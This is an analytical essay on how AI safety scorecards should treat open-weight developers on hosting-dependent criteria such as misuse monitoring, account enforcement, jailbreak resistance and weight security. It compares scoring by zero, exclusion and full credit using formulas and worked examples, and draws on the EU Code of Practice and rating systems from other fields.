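A developer that intends to give its weights away still has reason to guard them before release, even in the final week. Pre-release tests are supposed to be able to stop a release. If the developer finds that its model would help people make weapons, it can withhold the weights only if nobody has already taken them.

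### When a duty ends under the EU Code

A security duty can end when a developer publishes a model's weights. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety and security commitments that companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The commitments cover only general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU market. Signatories must protect such a model against theft and unauthorised access "until its parameters [weights] are made publicly available for download or securely deleted".

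A scorer can copy this rule almost directly. The duty runs from development until the weights are published, and outsiders can check whether that has happened. It applies to each model separately, so a company that publishes one model's weights must still protect the others. Before publication, the scorer can look for the security measures the Code requires. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says these include a registry of every device and location that holds the weights, controls against unauthorised copying, and restricted physical access to data centres.

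Under the Code, signatories also need not apply the security commitment to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, regardless of how they release their own model. This is presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one. The comparison applies to each version of a model separately, so a company with one weak version and one strong version must still protect the strong one.

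Under the exemption, weight security can stop applying to hosted developers too. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* put the best open-weight models about 15% behind closed systems in performance at the time of writing. The leading closed models would therefore not be exempt, but older and smaller ones could be, and more will be as open models improve. The commitment does not specify which capabilities to compare, and a specialised model might be worse than an open one at most tasks but better at finding software vulnerabilities. A scorer who adopts the exemption should therefore compare models on dangerous capabilities as well as overall performance.

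Samwald and colleagues define the monitoring period as lasting from when the company places the model on the market until it withdraws the model. Nine of their eleven example monitoring methods require no control over the servers running the model. These include collecting user feedback, taking incident reports, paying for bug reports, and searching software repositories, known malware and public forums for patterns of use. The tenth is logging inputs and outputs, which a developer can do only where it sees them. The last is monitoring hidden reasoning, which the list limits to models whose weights are not public.

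Companies that build their own products on the model must also monitor it within those products. Under the division by channel in step 2, a developer that offers the model as both a download and an app monitors the app directly and looks for outside signs of what happens to the downloaded copies.

Ending the monitoring period when a model is retired fits open weights less well. A developer that takes down its download page could argue that it has retired the model, even though copies still circulate. A scorecard should not adopt this end date unchanged, because the developer could then drop its reporting channels while people were still using the model.

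Criteria on resistance to attack still apply after a developer publishes its model's weights. The Code says safeguards must be robust enough against jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks, given the developer's release and distribution strategy. Publication makes this requirement harder to meet, because the likely attacker then has the weights. The Code's appendix on testing, reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the vice-chairs, commits developers to checking how far their safeguards have been circumvented, deactivated or subverted. How thorough the check must be depends on how much they rely on those safeguards when judging the risk acceptable.

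The Code adjusts the incident-reporting duty to what the developer can know. A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware that its model was involved, giving details to the best of its knowledge and noting what information is still missing. It must also search police and media reports, social media and research papers for incidents, and make it easier for users and companies that modify the model to report them. An open-weight developer can do all of this, though it will probably hear of fewer incidents.

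Signatories must give independent evaluators free access to their most capable model versions, and publishing the weights for download is one accepted way to do this. They must also provide the version with the fewest safeguards, so publishing only the finished model may not be enough.

Security is the only one of these duties that ends because the weights become public. The Code is a legal compliance tool for a small group of developers and gives no scores, so it doesn't settle how a scorer should handle the points. But its drafters had to decide which duties continue after publication, and they ended very few.

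### Step 5: write down the reason

The scorer should record the criterion, the model and channel, the cell's status, the fact about the release that supports that status, and the date. An entry for DeepSeek might read: "Account enforcement, V4, downloaded copies: not applicable, because anyone can run the published weights without an account. DeepSeek's own app is scored separately. Evidence to 3 June 2026."

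When a score sheet marks a criterion as not applicable, it should include the date and a supporting fact. The date matters because a company can publish the weights of a closed model or replace an open flagship with a closed one. The supporting fact gives the company something specific to dispute. It also lets readers who disagree with the scorer's rule recalculate the total, which they can't do if the sheet has only a dash.

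The EU Code requires signatories that depart from a listed security measure to justify the alternative in their report to the regulator, and those that use no independent evaluator to explain why the exception applied to them. A scorer who leaves out a criterion should likewise justify the omission.

### The four criteria after the procedure

The table applies the procedure to the four hosting-dependent criteria. "Early access" means use by outside testers or customers before the developer publishes the weights.

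| Criterion | Before release | Developer's own app or API | Downloaded copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| API misuse monitoring | Applies to early access | Applies | Not applicable |
| Account enforcement | Applies to early access | Applies | Not applicable |
| Jailbreak resistance | Applies | Applies to the whole service, including filters | Applies to the refusals trained into the model |
| Weight security | Applies | Applies only if the service runs unpublished weights | Not applicable |

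For a developer with early users and its own service, monitoring, enforcement and jailbreak resistance each apply in at least two of the three columns. If the service runs the same weights that the developer has published, weight security applies only in the first column. Monitoring and enforcement apply in at least one column unless the developer has neither early users nor a service. Weight security and jailbreak resistance can always be scored at least in part, because every developer holds its weights privately at first and anyone can test how a published model responds to jailbreaks.

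Developer O, an invented example, publishes its weights and hosts nothing. Its four blank cells were worth 40 of 100 points. If O had no early-access users, the procedure treats only monitoring and enforcement, worth 20 points, as inapplicable. For the other 20 points, the scorer can test the downloaded model for jailbreaks and ask how O protected the weights before release. If O started an API for the same model, all 40 points would apply at least partly, although monitoring and enforcement would cover only API users.

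None of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index is in O's position. The institute records that all nine train on user inputs by default, with various exceptions for business customers, so each runs a service that receives such inputs. All four criteria therefore apply to each company as a whole, including the three that publish their flagship weights. Excusing DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral from monitoring altogether would mean excusing them from monitoring services they run.

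An applicable criterion can still be hard to meet. According to press reports in the institute's evidence, OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account eight months before the attack in Canada, but did not detect a second account the shooter then opened. A scorer can record that the enforcement criterion applied and that OpenAI's enforcement fell short.

### Developers with both open and closed models

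Five of the nine companies keep their flagship model closed but publish weights for other models. The table lists these five companies, based on the institute's fine-tuning sheet, which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Closed flagship | Published models |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Muse Spark | Llama family, most recently Llama 4 Maverick |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 Max | Other models in the Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 series |
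| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | gpt-oss and gpt-oss-safeguard |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemma family, most recently Gemma 4 |
| xAI | Grok 4.2 | Grok 1 |

All four criteria apply in full to every model in the middle column. For the downloadable copies of the models on the right, monitoring and enforcement do not apply, jailbreak resistance covers only the refusals trained into the model, and weight security ended when the weights were published. A scorer who chooses a flagship model therefore also decides which criteria apply, possibly without noticing.

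Whether a criterion applies to a developer can change from one year to the next, as it did for Meta. Wan and colleagues counted Meta among the developers of open flagships in 2025, but the institute graded it on a closed flagship, Muse Spark, in 2026. A scorer who copied Meta's status from the earlier index would have excused it from criteria that Muse Spark can meet. Llama 4 is still available for download, though, and nothing Meta does with Muse Spark restores its control over copies of Llama 4. The status of Meta's jailbreak cell also depends on which model is treated as the flagship. The cell is unmeasured for Muse Spark because the institute found no results on any of its four benchmark collections. Any scorer could run the tests on Llama 4, since its weights are public.

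Whether a criterion applies to Alibaba depends more on which model the scorer selects. Wan and colleagues counted Alibaba as an open developer too, while the institute graded Qwen 3.5 Max, which Alibaba offers only through its own servers. Both descriptions are accurate because Alibaba has both open and closed models. Its 0.99 for jailbreak resistance came from a preview of the closed Qwen 3.6 Max. Somebody who downloads an open Qwen model gets a different model, so the score is not evidence of how that model behaves.

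The flagship is easier to identify for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because their open-weight models, gpt-oss and Gemma, are clearly secondary. The flagship rule therefore excludes both models from the benchmark comparisons. Yet gpt-oss is the closest real equivalent of Developer O's model, because OpenAI does not serve it through its API or ChatGPT.

A company could exploit this by keeping its best model closed and publishing one nearly as capable. The scorecard would then credit the company for monitoring and filters on the closed model and overlook the open one. A better rule is to grade each company's most capable model of each release type separately. Judging by the releases on the institute's sheet, the nine companies would need 14 entries, two for each of the five that release both open and closed models and one for each of the other four. The scorer could reasonably drop some entries,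 such as the one for Grok 1. That model dates from 2024 and is far weaker than the open models now available, so a misuser would have little reason to choose it.

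## What each scoring option does to the total

After deciding which criteria do not apply to a developer, the scorer can calculate the total using zero, exclusion, full credit or substitution. Each option amounts to putting a different value in the cells for those criteria, so one formula covers all four. A reader can use it to work out how much the choice could change a developer's total and which rivals the developer would pass.

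### One formula for four options

Let p be the share of the rubric's weight that falls on the disputed criteria, which here are the hosting-dependent ones. Let g be the developer's average on all the other criteria, and s the value that the scorer gives to the disputed part. Both g and s run from 0 (no points) to 1 (every point). Then:

total = g(1 − p) + s·p

| Option | Value of s | Total |
|---|---|---|
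| Zero | 0 | g(1 − p) |
| Exclusion | g | g |
| Full credit | 1 | g(1 − p) + p |
| Substitute criteria | Whatever the developer earns on the substitutes | g(1 − p) + s·p |

Excluding the criteria that do not apply gives the same total as scoring them at g, even though the scorer does not knowingly enter any value for them. The scorer divides the points earned on the rest, g(1 − p), by the weight of the rest, 1 − p, which leaves g. Setting s equal to g in the formula gives the same result, since g(1 − p) + g·p = g. *Missing data and Imputation*, a chapter from the manual of a software package for building indices, makes the general point that leaving a missing value out of a group's average is mathematically the same as filling the gap with that average, a practice sometimes known as "shadow imputation".

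Suppose the inapplicable criteria carry a share p of the total points, and a developer earns a share g of the points on the rest. Full credit always gives a total p higher than zero credit. Moving from zero credit to exclusion adds g·p, which helps strong developers most, and moving from exclusion to full credit adds (1 − g)·p, which helps weak developers most. If p is 0.25 and g is 0.2, the developer gets 15% with zero credit, 20% with exclusion and 40% with full credit.

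Two open-weight developers with the same blank cells rank in the same order whether those cells are scored as zero, excluded or given full credit, because the developer with the higher g has the higher total in all three cases. Only substitute criteria can reverse that order.

The formula holds for rubrics that combine marks by an ordinary weighted average, where a high mark on one criterion makes up for a low mark on another. *Compose*, a guide to an app for calculating index scores, also describes the weighted geometric mean, which multiplies marks together so that strengths only partly compensate for weaknesses. With that method, a single zero makes the whole total zero, even if the scorer entered it for a criterion that doesn't apply to the developer.

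### Three developers and four results

Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria worth one point each, with part marks allowed. Five of the criteria depend on hosting, so p is 0.25. Developers C and W host their models. Developer O, as before, publishes its weights and hosts nothing, but it has new marks for this larger rubric.

| Developer | Points on the other 15 criteria | Points on the 5 disputed criteria | Total |
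|---|---|---|---|
| C | 8 | 4 | 60% |
| W | 7.5 | 2.5 | 50% |
| O | 9.6 | blank | depends on the option |

O scores highest on the 15 criteria that apply to every developer, with g = 9.6 ÷ 15 = 0.64. Suppose O earns 1.5 of the 5 points on the substitute criteria.

| Option | Points O receives on the 5 disputed criteria | O's total | O's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 48% | third |
| Substitute criteria | 1.5 | 55.5% | second |
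| Exclusion | 3.2, by implication | 64% | first |
| Full credit | 5 | 73% | first |

Depending on which option the scorer chooses, O can finish first, second or third with the same practices. The choice moves O's total by 25 points, and C and W are only ten points apart.

Reviewers on a panel may choose different scoring options, and averaging their scores can then produce a ranking that none of them would have given. Suppose seven reviewers, the number on the AI Safety Index panel, agree on every mark, but three score O's blank cells zero and four exclude them. The three put O last with 48%, and the four put it first with 64%. The average is 57.1%, which puts O second. Reviewers could differ more in the actual index because the Future of Life Institute fixes no weights within a domain, so each reviewer may have a different p as well as a different s.

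### What a scorer assumes by excluding criteria

Excluding the five criteria has the same effect on O's total as setting s to g. O is scored as if it had earned 64% on them, or 3.2 points, even if the scorer only meant to leave the subject out. W earned less than that by monitoring its users and enforcing its rules, and C earned more.

This assumption would be wrong for C, which earned 53.3% on the other 15 criteria and 80% on the disputed five. Excluding those five would lower C's total from 60% to 53.3%. A company's safety work in one area can be a poor guide to its work in another, particularly if it has put most of its effort into one of them.

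The same happens with real companies. In the transparency index by Wan and colleagues, Anthropic earned at most 3 of the 34 points for disclosing how it built its model (under 9%). It scored between 26 and 46 overall, so it must have earned at least 23 of the other 66 points (about 35%). An estimate of those 66 points based on its average for the first 34 would have been off by a factor of about four.

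Criminology researchers have studied the same assumption under the name of proration. *The Effect of Missing Item Data on the Relative Predictive Accuracy* (Perley-Robertson, Pham and Hilton, 2025) examines two checklists for estimating whether a man who has assaulted his partner will do it again. Assessors often cannot answer every item. If they add up only the items they have, they effectively score the missing ones zero and underestimate the risk. If they prorate, they average the available items and so assume that the man would score similarly on the rest.

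The researchers took the files of 267 men and randomly deleted up to half of the checklist items, first for a third of the men, then for two thirds, then for all of them. They compared adding up the remaining items, proration, and a more elaborate statistical method of filling the gaps. None of the three changed how well the scores ranked the men by risk of reoffending, but adding up the remaining items understated the risk. The researchers conclude that proration is better than simple addition in practice.

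This gives some support for excluding missing items over scoring them zero, but it only partly carries over to scorecards. Perley-Robertson and colleagues deleted items at random, so the missing items were on average like the ones that remained. Hosting-dependent criteria go missing together because they all concern what happens after release. The checklists can also be tested against who was later charged or convicted, whereas a safety scorecard usually has no comparable outcome. A ranking of nine companies can change noticeably when two swap places, while one such swap among 267 men would barely affect a checklist's accuracy.

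O has no true score for closing the accounts of people who run its model at home, whereas a police officer who can't find out whether a man has a history of mental illness is missing an answer that exists. A statistical method for filling gaps would therefore have nothing to estimate for O. It would also have little data to work with. *Missing data and Imputation* warns that the regression method fails when there are more indicators than cases, as there are in an index of nine companies and 37 indicators.

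The same manual describes filling a gap with the average of the other cases instead of the developer's own average. For O, that would be the average of C's 80% and W's 50%, which is 65%, and O's total would be 64.25%. This is close to the result of exclusion only because O's own average, 64%, happens to be close to 65%. O's total would also rise whenever its rivals improved their monitoring.

### The break-even value

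A reader who distrusts all of these values can ask a different question: how well would O have to do on the disputed criteria to draw level with a given rival? Call the rival's total T. Setting O's total equal to T gives g(1 − p) + s·p = T, and solving for s gives the break-even value:

s* = (T − g(1 − p)) / p

O earns 0.48 of the rubric from the undisputed criteria. It finishes ahead of W if s, its share of the 5 disputed points, is above (0.50 − 0.48) ÷ 0.25 = 0.08, or 0.4 points. It finishes ahead of C if s is above (0.60 − 0.48) ÷ 0.25 = 0.48, or 2.4 points.

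The substitute score of 0.3 lies between the two values, so O finishes between W and C. A scorer must believe that O's efforts deserve almost nothing to put it below W, or nearly half marks to put it above C. People can debate those claims by looking at what O has done, which is easier than debating whether exclusion is fair in general.

The treatment of the blank cells can decide which of the two developers finishes higher only when the break-even value is between 0 and 1. Below 0, the developer stays ahead of its rival even with no credit for those cells, and above 1, it stays behind even with full credit.

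Checking each cell before choosing an option can settle some of these comparisons. Suppose the scorer finds that two of the five criteria, jailbreak resistance and weight security, partly apply to O, and O earns 1.2 of those 2 points. O then has 10.8 of 17 points, and only 3 criteria, or 15% of the rubric, are still in dispute, so its total lies between 54% and 69%. O's break-even value against W falls below zero, so O is ahead of W however the scorer treats the remaining cells. Against C, the break-even value is (0.60 − 0.54) ÷ 0.15 = 0.40, so that comparison is still open.

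The break-even value also follows from the two developers' marks alone. O leads C by 1.6 points on the 15 shared criteria, and C has 4 points on the disputed five. O therefore needs 4 − 1.6 = 2.4 points on those five to catch up, which is the same 0.48 per criterion. This makes it easier to see that p matters so much because the more weight the rubric puts on the disputed criteria, the less O's lead on the rest adds to the total.

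The next table keeps every developer's averages as they are and changes only the share of the rubric that depends on hosting.

| Share p | C | W | O with zero | O with exclusion | O with full credit | O's break-even value against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% | 50% | 57.6% | 64% | 67.6% | below 0 |
| 25% | 60% | 50% | 48% | 64% | 73% | 0.48 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 50% | 32% | 64% | 82% | 0.69 |

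When 10% of the rubric depends on hosting, O ranks first even if the scorer gives it zero on all the disputed criteria. At 50%, excluding those criteria no longer puts O first, because C gets much more credit for the safeguards it does well. Even with zero on those criteria, O beats C if less than about 12% of the rubric depends on hosting, and W if less than about 22% does. Below each threshold, O beats that rival under every option.

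O's total with exclusion is 64% in every row. Excluding the disputed criteria makes O's total independent of their weights, so doubling the weight of monitoring doesn't change it. C's total still depends on those weights.

### Removing the criteria for every developer

Exclusion bases O's total on 15 criteria and its rivals' totals on 20. Perley-Robertson and colleagues note the same effect in proration, where missing items effectively redefine the scale for each person. A scorer can avoid this by removing the disputed criteria for all three developers. That leaves O at 64% and W at 50%, while C falls to 8 ÷ 15, or 53.3%.

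The order is the same as with ordinary exclusion, but O's lead over C grows from 4 points to 10.7. C's score drops because the five removed criteria were its best. W's score stays the same because it earned 50% on those criteria and 50% on everything else. Removing the criteria for everybody changes the scores of hosted developers, which ordinary exclusion does not, and it lowers scores most for those that did best on the removed criteria.

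Removing the five disputed criteria can even reverse the ranking of two hosted developers. Suppose W had earned 8.5 points on the other 15 criteria and 1.5 on the disputed five. Its total on the full rubric would still be 50%, ten percentage points behind C. After removal, W would overtake C, 56.7% to 53.3%, because O had published its weights and C's good record on monitoring and enforcement would no longer count.

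The number of removed criteria can also grow with each open-weight developer on the list. If one developer has no early users and another has no service, the scorer has to remove every criterion that does not apply to at least one of them. *Missing data and Imputation* mentions deleting every indicator with a gap as one possible approach, but calls it too restrictive in many cases.

### Exclusion inside a single domain

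The calculations so far pool all 20 criteria. If the scorer instead gives each domain equal weight, excluding criteria from one domain raises the weight of that domain's remaining criteria.

Suppose the rubric has a safeguards domain with 8 criteria, including the 5 disputed ones, and a second domain with the other 12. Each domain counts for half of the total. Before any exclusion, each safeguards criterion is worth one sixteenth of the total. After the scorer excludes the 5 disputed criteria for O, each of the remaining 3 is worth one sixth, four times as much as a criterion in the other domain.

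Suppose O's 9.6 points are 1.2 out of 3 in safeguards and 8.4 out of 12 in the other domain. C's and W's points are the same as before, split between the domains as the table shows.

| Developer | Safeguards | Other domain | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 5.6 of 8 (70%) | 6.4 of 12 (53.3%) | 61.7% |
| W | 4 of 8 (50%) | 6 of 12 (50%) | 50% |
| O, with exclusion | 1.2 of 3 (40%) | 8.4 of 12 (70%) | 55% |

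Excluding the criteria that do not apply put O first in the pooled rubric, with 64%. Here it puts O second, with 55%, because three criteria on which O did badly now count for half of its total. If O had earned 2.4 of those 3 points and 7.2 of the other 12, it would still have 9.6 points, but its total would be 70% and it would be first by a wide margin.

The formula still works if p is the share of weight instead of the share of criteria. The disputed criteria are only a quarter of the list, but they make up five eighths of a domain that counts for half of the total, so p is 31.25%. O's break-even value against C rises from 0.48 to 0.61. Exclusion inside the domain also changes s, because the scorer now assumes that O would have done as well on the disputed criteria as it did on the other three in that domain, where it scored 40%, instead of as well as it did on all the remaining criteria.

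An average from the same domain could be a better guide, since the domain's criteria cover related subjects. But it can be based on very few marks, as it is here.

The effect of leaving out an indicator can depend on how many others are in its domain. If a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute weighted all indicators in a domain equally, leaving out one of the four on safety frameworks would raise each of the others from 1/24 of the overall grade to 1/18. Leaving out one of the ten on information sharing would raise each of the others only from 1/60 to 1/54. Wan and colleagues avoid this difference by adding up points across their three domains, which have 34, 30 and 36 indicators. Leaving out one indicator for a company would raise each of the others from 1/100 of the total to 1/99, whichever domain it came from.

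### Why a smaller denominator makes a score less stable

When a scorer divides by fewer criteria, each mark has a larger effect on the total. In the pooled example, one criterion is worth 5 percentage points when the total is divided by 20 and 6.7 when it is divided by 15. If the scorer changes one of O's criteria from full marks to zero, O's total with exclusion falls from 64% to 57.3%, and C moves into first place. In the domain example, each of the three remaining safeguards criteria is worth 16.7 percentage points of the overall total.

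The two scorers who marked each company in the transparency index disagreed on 10.6% of items. If such disagreements occur independently and are as likely to raise a company's score as to lower it, the difference between the two scorers' totals has a standard deviation of about 3 points with 100 yes-or-no criteria, 7 points with 20, 8 points with 15 and 19 points with 3. O's lead over C with exclusion is 4 points. Real disagreements probably cluster in the criteria with the vaguest wording, which could make the standard deviation larger or smaller, but it would still shrink with the square root of the number of criteria. Cutting 20 criteria to 15 therefore increases it by about 15%, and cutting 8 to 3 increases it by about 63%.

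In an extreme case, the result can depend on a single mark. *Compose* gives the example of a unit (the thing that an index scores) with five indicator values of 20, 35, 70, 18 and 12, which average 31. A second unit has a value for only one of the five indicators, 65, so it averages 65 and looks twice as good, though its other four values are unknown. If only its third indicator had been available, the first unit would have scored 70.

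A scorer who enters zero or full credit for criteria that don't apply keeps the denominator at 20, so each mark on the applicable criteria still counts for 5 points. This makes the total steadier, and scorers can't differ on the five cells that hold a constant. But the total isn't necessarily more accurate, because the constant can be wrong by the same amount every time.

The usual safeguard for exclusion is to require that a developer have marks for a minimum share of the criteria. *Compose* suggests 60% as an example, applied separately to each group of indicators, and groups that fall below it get no score. *Managing missing items in the Fagerström Test for Nicotine Dependence* prorates scores on a six-item questionnaire only when a person has answered at least three items. One of the two domestic violence checklists allows assessors to prorate up to five of its 13 items, so they must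 score at least eight (about 62%).

O passes all of these limits in the pooled rubric, where it has marks on 75% of the criteria. It fails them all in the safeguards domain, where it has marks on three of eight. With the 60% limit, the scorer would leave O's safeguards domain blank. Only one of the two domains would then have a score, so O would get no overall total either. If the scorer applied the limit to the domains but not to the overall total, O's weakest area would drop out of its score, and O would rank first with 70% from the other domain alone.

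There is little evidence for any particular limit on proration. *The Effect of Missing Item Data on the Relative Predictive Accuracy of Correctional Risk Assessment Tools*, an earlier study by Perley-Robertson and others, reviewed the origins of some checklists' proration rules and found no sign that the rules were based on data. A scorer who adopts a limit of 50% or 60% is following a convention, and should set it before seeing which AI developers it would affect.

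## Reasons for and against zero, exclusion and full credit

The way a scorer fills blank cells can change a developer's rank, so the scorer needs a reason for choosing zero, exclusion or full credit. Zero can be justified by the risk that remains once the weights are public, and exclusion by what the developer could have done about that risk. Two established standards outside AI give full credit, and it also suits AI developers on a few criteria, although it looks the least plausible of the three options.

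### Zero and the unmonitored public

Suppose somebody asks a downloaded model for help breaking into a hospital's network. The developer doesn't see the request, and the hospital is in the same danger whether the developer neglected to monitor its users or gave up the ability to. People who read a scorecard to learn whether anybody is watching for misuse should find out that nobody is. Excluding the monitoring criterion hides this, because the developer's total comes out as if it monitored users about as well as it does everything else.

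The developer also chose this situation, since it could have kept the weights private. The UK AI Security Institute lists withholding high-risk systems as one way to manage open-weight risk and calls it a strong defence against many of the harms that could follow from release. Excluding a criterion because the release made it impossible to meet would excuse the developer from a consequence of its own choice.

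The comparison with the landlord is imperfect, because bricking up an exit makes nobody safer, while publishing weights lets many outsiders look for faults in a model. The institute lists this among the benefits of open models, along with greater transparency and a less concentrated market. Hosting-dependent criteria cover what the developer gave up but not these benefits. A supporter of zero can answer that other criteria should reward those benefits, but a rubric written for hosted models may not include such criteria.

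A more serious objection is that zero treats careful and careless developers alike. One developer might remove material on weapons from its training data, then give auditors full access so they can fine-tune the model to find the worst it could do. Another might publish an equally capable model untested. Both get zero for monitoring and enforcement. Yet the institute considers training-data filtering and full-access audits two of the most important techniques for open weights. In its research with EleutherAI, a non-profit AI lab, and the University of Oxford, filtering was over ten times more effective at resisting harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training. Özcan and colleagues point out that there is no common standard, so one company can do minimal evaluation and publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

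The scorer can reward the careful developer under criteria on testing, but zeros on the hosting-dependent criteria limit its total score. If those criteria carry a quarter of the points, the developer can't get more than 75%, and a rival that hosts its model and scores 76% would beat it however well it had prepared the release. The developer would also get the same score on those criteria as a host that could read its logs but doesn't.

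A zero also doesn't vary with how dangerous the model is. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others. Size is an imperfect guide to capability, but the smallest of these models would probably be of little use for planning a cyberattack. A missing monitoring team matters much less for such a model than for one near the frontier, but both would get a zero.

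Scoring zero can also penalise a developer several times for the decision to publish its weights. The Future of Life Institute's index already has an indicator that marks companies down for releasing weights without tamper-resistant safeguards. If a reviewer also gave zeros for monitoring, account enforcement, hosted filters and weight security, the company would lose marks in five places for one decision.

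A supporter of zero could reply that the public has lost several protections, so the company should lose several marks. That would be right if each protection stopped harms that the others missed. But monitoring and enforcement prevent many of the same harms, because a host usually has to detect an abuser before it can close the abuser's account. A scorer who uses zero should therefore group the criteria that protect against the same harm and count the loss once, or drop the separate penalty for releasing the weights.

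### Exclusion and the reward for publishing

Exclusion is fair in that no developer loses marks for failing to do something it cannot do. It also suits a scorecard meant to change behaviour. Ranking Digital Rights, which grades technology and telecoms companies on free expression and privacy, explains in its *Methods & Standards* that it tries to do this through indicators that set "high but achievable standards". A company can respond to a low mark for a weak privacy policy by writing a better one, but it can do nothing about a zero for failing to close accounts that do not exist, so the zero gives it no reason to improve anything.

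Under exclusion, a company can raise its score by publishing its model weights. Suppose a hosted developer earns 0.50 of the points on ordinary criteria and 0.20 on hosting-dependent ones, which count for a quarter of the total score. Its total is 0.50 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.425. If it then publishes the model weights and closes its own service, the scorer excludes the hosting-dependent criteria and the total rises to 0.50, even though the company has improved nothing and misuse monitoring has gone from poor to nonexistent.

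| Treatment after publication | Total while hosting | Total after publishing | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 42.5% | 37.5% | −5 |
| Exclusion | 42.5% | 50% | +7.5 |
| Full credit | 42.5% | 62.5% | +20 |

To gain the same 7.5 points while still hosting, the company would have to raise its marks on the hosting-dependent criteria from 0.20 to 0.50. That could mean hiring investigators, building better filters and reporting on both.

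If g is the company's average on ordinary criteria, h its average on hosting-dependent ones and p their share of the weight, exclusion changes the total by p(g − h). Publishing therefore raises the score of any company that does worse on hosting-dependent criteria than on the rest. If the company in the example had earned 0.80 on the hosting-dependent criteria, its total would have been 57.5%, and publishing would have lowered it to 50%. Exclusion thus rewards the companies with the weakest safeguards for giving them up, while lowering the scores of those that give up the strongest.

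Few companies would publish a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars to gain a few points on a scorecard. Their reasons are more likely to be commercial. But whatever the motive, a reader who sees the company's score rise from 42.5% to 50% in a year will think it has become safer.

Scoring the release decision under its own criterion reduces the gain from exclusion, but one criterion may not be enough to remove it. Suppose the example's rubric has 20 equal criteria, five of which depend on hosting. While the company hosts its model, it has 7.5 points on the other 15 and one point on the five, or 8.5 out of 20 (42.5%). Suppose also that one of the 15 covers how carefully the company decides what to release, and that the company's score on it falls from full marks to zero when it publishes the weights without any risk assessment. With the five hosting criteria excluded, the company now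 has 6.5 out of 15 (43.3%), slightly more than before. If two criteria covered the release decision and the company fell from full marks to zero on both, its total would be 36.7%, lower than when it hosted the model.

Scoring each release channel separately also reduces this incentive. If the company publishes its weights but keeps its API, the scorer can still give its monitoring and enforcement on the API 0.20, and the total stays at 42.5%. To reach 50%, the company would have to close its API as well, which none of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index has done. The incentive is strongest when a scorer excuses a company from these criteria altogether because its flagship model is open.

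### Full credit where nothing is left to protect

Full credit makes sense when publication removes the danger itself. For example, a developer that publishes its weights and runs no service never receives users' conversations, so it cannot leak them. Its users are as safe from a leak at the developer as they would be if it had the best security team. On a criterion about preventing such leaks, a zero would understate their safety, and excluding the criterion would treat the developer as if it protected conversations only as well as it meets the other criteria.

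Even when an open-weight developer holds no user conversations, whoever runs the model may have them. A hospital that runs the model on its own machines has to protect its patients' records itself, and a third party that hosts the model for paying customers may log everything they type. The developer deserves full credit on a criterion about leaks from its own systems. But to score whether users' conversations are safe wherever the model runs, a scorer would also need to know how the hosts handle them.

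Full credit would be misleading for misuse monitoring, because a developer with no means of detecting an espionage campaign like the one Anthropic caught on its servers would get the top mark. Full credit also rewards publishing a model more than exclusion does. Publishing changes a hosted developer's total by p(1 − h), where p is the share of the total that depends on hosting and h is the developer's score on those criteria. Any hosted developer with less than perfect marks on them would therefore gain by giving up its safeguards.

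### Did the hazard vanish, or only the means of control?

Criteria on leaked conversations and misuse monitoring can both be inapplicable to a developer, but with different effects on the people they are meant to protect. A developer that stops collecting conversations removes the risk of a leak there, whereas one that stops hosting its model loses the means of catching misuse while people can still misuse the model.

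To apply the test, a scorer can name who would be hurt and how, and then ask whether this could still happen after the weights are published. For example, an enforcement criterion exists because of what abusers do with a model, and they can do the same things with an open-weight model without an account. A scorer who looks only at what the criterion mentions could miss this, because an open-weight developer has no accounts to police.

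API misuse monitoring is meant to protect people from fraud, hacking or worse. Publishing a model's weights does nothing to protect them, and it removes a way of discovering attacks. Full credit for monitoring is therefore wrong for downloaded copies, as is full credit for account enforcement.

The jailbreak hazard also remains when a developer publishes a model's weights, and publication increases it because attackers can retrain the model to stop refusing. Özcan and colleagues cite a study in which ordinary users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something else, and standard tests often failed to detect the change. Since the scorer can still test the released model, jailbreak resistance gets an ordinary mark and needs none of the three options for a blank cell.

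Weight security is harder to score because the answer depends on how the scorer describes the hazard. Publishing the weights removes the risk of theft but lets dangerous people run the model without supervision. Full credit would give a company that posts its weights on Hugging Face the same mark as one that successfully defends its weights against a hostile state. Zero would penalise the company for not protecting weights it chose to publish. The best treatment is to exclude the criterion for published weights and count the wider hazard once, under the release decision.

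### What other rating and audit systems do

Four scoring and auditing systems in other fields have written rules for items that don't apply to everybody. Two exclude those items, two give full credit for them, and none scores them zero.

Ranking Digital Rights' *Corporate Accountability Index Research Indicators* (2020) leaves questions that do not apply out of a company's score, so they "will not be counted for or against a company". The method covers 26 companies, including 14 that run digital platforms and 12 that run telephone and broadband networks. Researchers break each indicator into questions called elements and give each element 100 points for full disclosure, 50 for partial disclosure and zero for none. They also record whether a company's published policy fails to answer a question or whether they found no policy at all. Both earn zero, but readers can distinguish them from each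 other and from "not applicable".

The organisation needs such a rule because some of its indicators apply only to certain companies. A search engine has no mobile network to shut down, so the indicator on network shutdowns is for telecoms companies only. Another begins "If the company engages in zero-rating", which means letting customers use certain online services without using up their data allowance. Its eight elements cover whether the company assesses how its zero-rating programme affects human rights.

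Exclusion also creates an incentive here, but a harmless one. A company that scores badly on the zero-rating elements could presumably improve its average by ending its zero-rating programme. Ranking Digital Rights regards these programmes as a threat to net neutrality, the principle that networks should treat all traffic alike, so it would have little reason to object. Once the programme ends, it can't harm anybody. This part of the reasoning doesn't carry over to a developer that escapes a monitoring criterion by publishing its weights, because the hazard remains.

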